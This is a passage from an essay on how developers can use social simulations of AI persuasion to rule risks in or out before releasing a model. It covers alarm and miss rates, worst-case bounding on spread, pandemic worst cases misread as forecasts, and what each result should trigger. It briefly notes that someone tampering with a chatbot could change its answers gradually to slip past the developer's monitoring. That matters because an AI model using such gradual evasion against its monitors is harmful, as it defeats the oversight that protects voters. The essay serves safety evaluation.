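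Dethier is right that a model with a good track record can rule things out. Social simulations of persuasion are better at ruling risks in than ruling them out because they lack the track record that climate models have. This asymmetry could disappear if they acquired one.

### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

To illustrate the role of the track record, suppose developers are considering releasing 1,000 AI models, 100 of which pose a serious persuasion risk. Before any simulation, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 10%.

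A selective simulation flags 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. A pessimistic simulation, whose assumptions favour spread, flags 98% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones.

| | Selective simulation | Pessimistic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for dangerous models | 60 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Alarms for harmless models | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Chance of serious risk after an alarm | 60 of 105, or 57% | 98 of 548, or 18% |
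| Chance of serious risk after no alarm | 40 of 895, or 4.5% | 2 of 452, or 0.4% |

The selective simulation is good at ruling risks in. An alarm raises the chance that the risk is real from 10% to 57%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 4.5%. The pessimistic simulation is good at ruling risks out. It raises so many alarms that each is weak evidence, but when it raises none, the chance falls to 0.4%.

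The general rule is easiest to state in odds. Let m be the share of dangerous models that the simulation misses, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags as dangerous.

An alarm multiplies the odds of serious risk by (1 − m) / f.

Silence divides them by (1 − f) / m.

For the selective simulation, an alarm multiplies the odds by 12 and silence divides them by about 2.4. For the pessimistic one, an alarm multiplies them by about 2 and silence divides them by 25. As long as a simulation does better than chance, an alarm changes the odds more than silence does exactly when its miss rate, m, is higher than its false alarm rate, f. Such a simulation is better at ruling risks in than ruling them out.

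Lowering the total that counts as an alarm helps make a simulation pessimistic only if dangerous AI models tend to produce larger simulated totals than harmless ones. If the danger lies in private group chats and the simulation has none, both kinds of model may produce the same totals, and a lower threshold would flag more of both without distinguishing between them.

For AI persuasion, a simulation's false-alarm rate and miss rate are both unknown, but the false-alarm rate would be easier to measure. If a developer simulated 59 past campaigns that had little effect and the simulation raised no alarms, the developer could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for such campaigns was below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the simulation misses fewer than 2% of harmful campaigns, the developer would need to simulate 149 campaigns that did serious harm and get an alarm for every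 one, but nobody has adequate records of even one such campaign by a frontier AI system.

This gives ruling in a practical advantage. A low false-alarm rate is not enough, since a simulation that never raises an alarm has a perfect one, so the developer also needs some reason to think that the simulation responds to real danger. But if the simulation caught only 30% of dangers and its false-alarm rate was 5%, an alarm would still multiply the odds by six. Silence would divide them by less than 1.4. (The archive of failed campaigns may also contain a few that succeeded without anybody noticing, which would make some correct alarms look false.)

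### Ruling out with a worst case

Engineers often rule dangers out by calculation, commonly with a bounding analysis. They set every uncertain input to the worst value anyone can reasonably defend and check that the result stays within the limit. This is an extreme version of the pessimistic simulation. It will fail many safe designs, but it will not pass a dangerous one if the inputs really are worst cases and nothing important is missing.

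This can work for persuasion if the release is small enough. Suppose a developer gives 20,000 people access to a chatbot and wants to show that tampering with it would change fewer than 50,000 votes. The developer can assume that the chatbot changes every user's vote. If each person whose vote changes then changes the votes of at most 0.5 others on average, the total is at most 40,000. The developer doesn't need to know how persuasive the chatbot is, but it still needs a defensible upper limit for R (0.5 here).

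That limit is hard to find because spread has a tipping point at R = 1. If the highest defensible value is 0.95, the total number of people persuaded is at most 20 times the number persuaded directly. If it is 1.05, the only bound on the total is the number of people who could be persuaded at all, which might be the whole electorate. A small disagreement about R can therefore decide whether the analysis rules out a disaster.

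A deadline can help limit the total number of people persuaded. If tampering could begin only three weeks before an election, and each round of persuasion took a week, there would be time for three further rounds. Even with R at 2, the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times the number persuaded directly. But if people passed the message on within a day, there would be time for 21 further rounds, and the multiplier would exceed four million. The developer would therefore also have to defend a limit on how fast the message spreads.

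People also adapt, unlike a wing. An intruder can look for weaknesses in the developer's analysis, and one who learns that the developer watches for sudden changes in the chatbot's answers will make the changes gradually. Voters adapt too, so last year's worst value may not be the worst next year.

Developers may not even know which value is the worst. Engineers know that a heavier load is worse for a wing, but in the *Belief Cascades* simulations, a dense network hindered a single persuader and helped the same persuader against an opponent. A developer therefore could not tell whether a dense network was the worst case without knowing whether anyone would argue back. Curry also warns that several extreme values may partly cancel out when inputs affect each other.

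Finally, a scenario that sets many inputs to their worst-case values may be very improbable. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all three are is one in 8,000. But the inputs may well be correlated. A bitter election, for example, could lead more people to ask the chatbot about politics and more people to argue with their friends, which would make the combination much more likely.

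Curry uses "conceivable worst case" for a scenario in which every input is at its worst, and considers it of academic interest only. Curry finds two milder kinds of scenario more relevant to planning: those with at most one assumption that borders on the impossible, and those that combine several extreme inputs but survive attempts to refute them. That makes sense for planning, but the most extreme scenario can still be useful in a safety case. The developer has strong evidence that the risk is low if a release stays within the limit even in that scenario, but learns very little if the release exceeds the limit.

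### When a scenario becomes a forecast

A worst-case scenario is useful only if its readers know that it is a worst case. The British government's experience with epidemics suggests that they often do not.

British plans for a flu pandemic included a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, an independent review of the response to swine flu, Hine (2010) treated this figure as a basis for spending decisions. Hine did not recommend a correct figure, but said that ministers would have to consider whether to pay for the capacity to cope with the worst case, and proposed that a working group review how officials calculated such scenarios.

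Covid-19 came ten years later. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four governments in the United Kingdom knew of a reasonable worst case in which the virus would infect up to four in five people and kill a great many. The Inquiry concluded that they still failed to appreciate the danger, and it called February 2020 "a lost month". It also found that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling" (quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

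A forecast describes what will probably happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance that nobody changes their behaviour. Somebody who mistakes a worst-case scenario for a forecast will conclude that the modellers were wrong when it does not come true, even if people prevented it by acting on the warning. They may then ignore the next warning.

The Inquiry itself later overstated a model's result. Its executive summary said that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The main report had given this only as an estimate of what "could have" happened. After the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that the word was too definitive. The Inquiry had dropped the uncertainty when it condensed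 an 800-page report into a short summary. The reply added that this did not change the overall finding, which rested on much more than one model. A summary can drop the conditions on a worst-case estimate in the same way, though the 23,000 figure was an estimate about the past and not a worst case.

A board deciding whether to release an AI model will probably read a summary too. Suppose the modellers write that up to 400,000 votes could change if R is 0.95 and nobody corrects the false claim. In the summary, this could easily become "the model could change 400,000 votes". A reassuring result is at least as easy to distort. "We saw no large spread in 1,000 runs without group chats" could become "simulations established that large spread does not occur". Even in the shortest summary, developers should state the main conditions in the same sentence as the result.

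### What each result should trigger

Whether a risk is credible enough to act on depends partly on what the action costs. In the illustration with 1,000 AI models, suppose a safeguard would prevent the harm entirely and cost 1% as much as the harm. It is worth having whenever the chance of serious risk is above 1%. That chance is 10% before any simulation and 4.5% after a negative result from the selective simulation, so the safeguard is worthwhile in both cases. Only a negative result from the pessimistic simulation, which lowers the chance to 0.4%, would justify dropping it.

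Now suppose the only way to prevent the harm is a long delay that is 30% as bad as the harm. An alarm from the selective simulation would justify the delay because it raises the chance of harm to 57%, but an alarm from the pessimistic one raises it only to 18%, which is too low. A developer should therefore work out beforehand which decision a simulation could change, and choose the simulation accordingly.

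With unknown error rates, nobody can do this calculation exactly for AI persuasion. The following responses are still reasonable:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The alarm depends on one untested assumption. | Test the assumption in a trial with people, and use cheap safeguards in the meantime. |
| The alarm persists across the range of assumptions that human data support. | Add mitigations before release, such as faster detection of tampering or a limit on the number of users. |
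| Small changes to the inputs turn quiet runs into alarms. | Widen the safety margin, because the real system may be near a tipping point. |
| An ordinary simulation stays quiet. | Keep existing safeguards, and monitor the mechanisms that the simulation leaves out. |
| A bounding analysis stays within the limit. | Release on the terms that the analysis assumed, and monitor whether the inputs stay within their bounds. |

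Suppose a simulation's alarm depends on the assumption that each user repeats a chatbot's arguments to five friends. Researchers could run a trial in which they ask volunteers, a week after a conversation, whom they had told about it. If the average was 0.3 friends, the developer could withdraw the alarm. If it was six, the developer would have good reason to pay for mitigations, but would still need to find out how many of those friends changed their minds. The developer should decide before the trial which result would lead it to withdraw the alarm.

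Too many false alarms would damage trust in simulations. Luo and colleagues warn that simulation developers who repeatedly overpromise will quickly lose policymakers' trust, and a company's board would probably lose patience even sooner.

Developers need to be most disciplined about following up when a simulation shows no sign of harm, because that result seems to require no response. If the simulation left out group chats, the developer should ask users after release whether they share the chatbot's political answers in group chats, and how often other members pass them on. If such sharing is common, the developer should stop relying on the result and repeat the simulation with group chats included.
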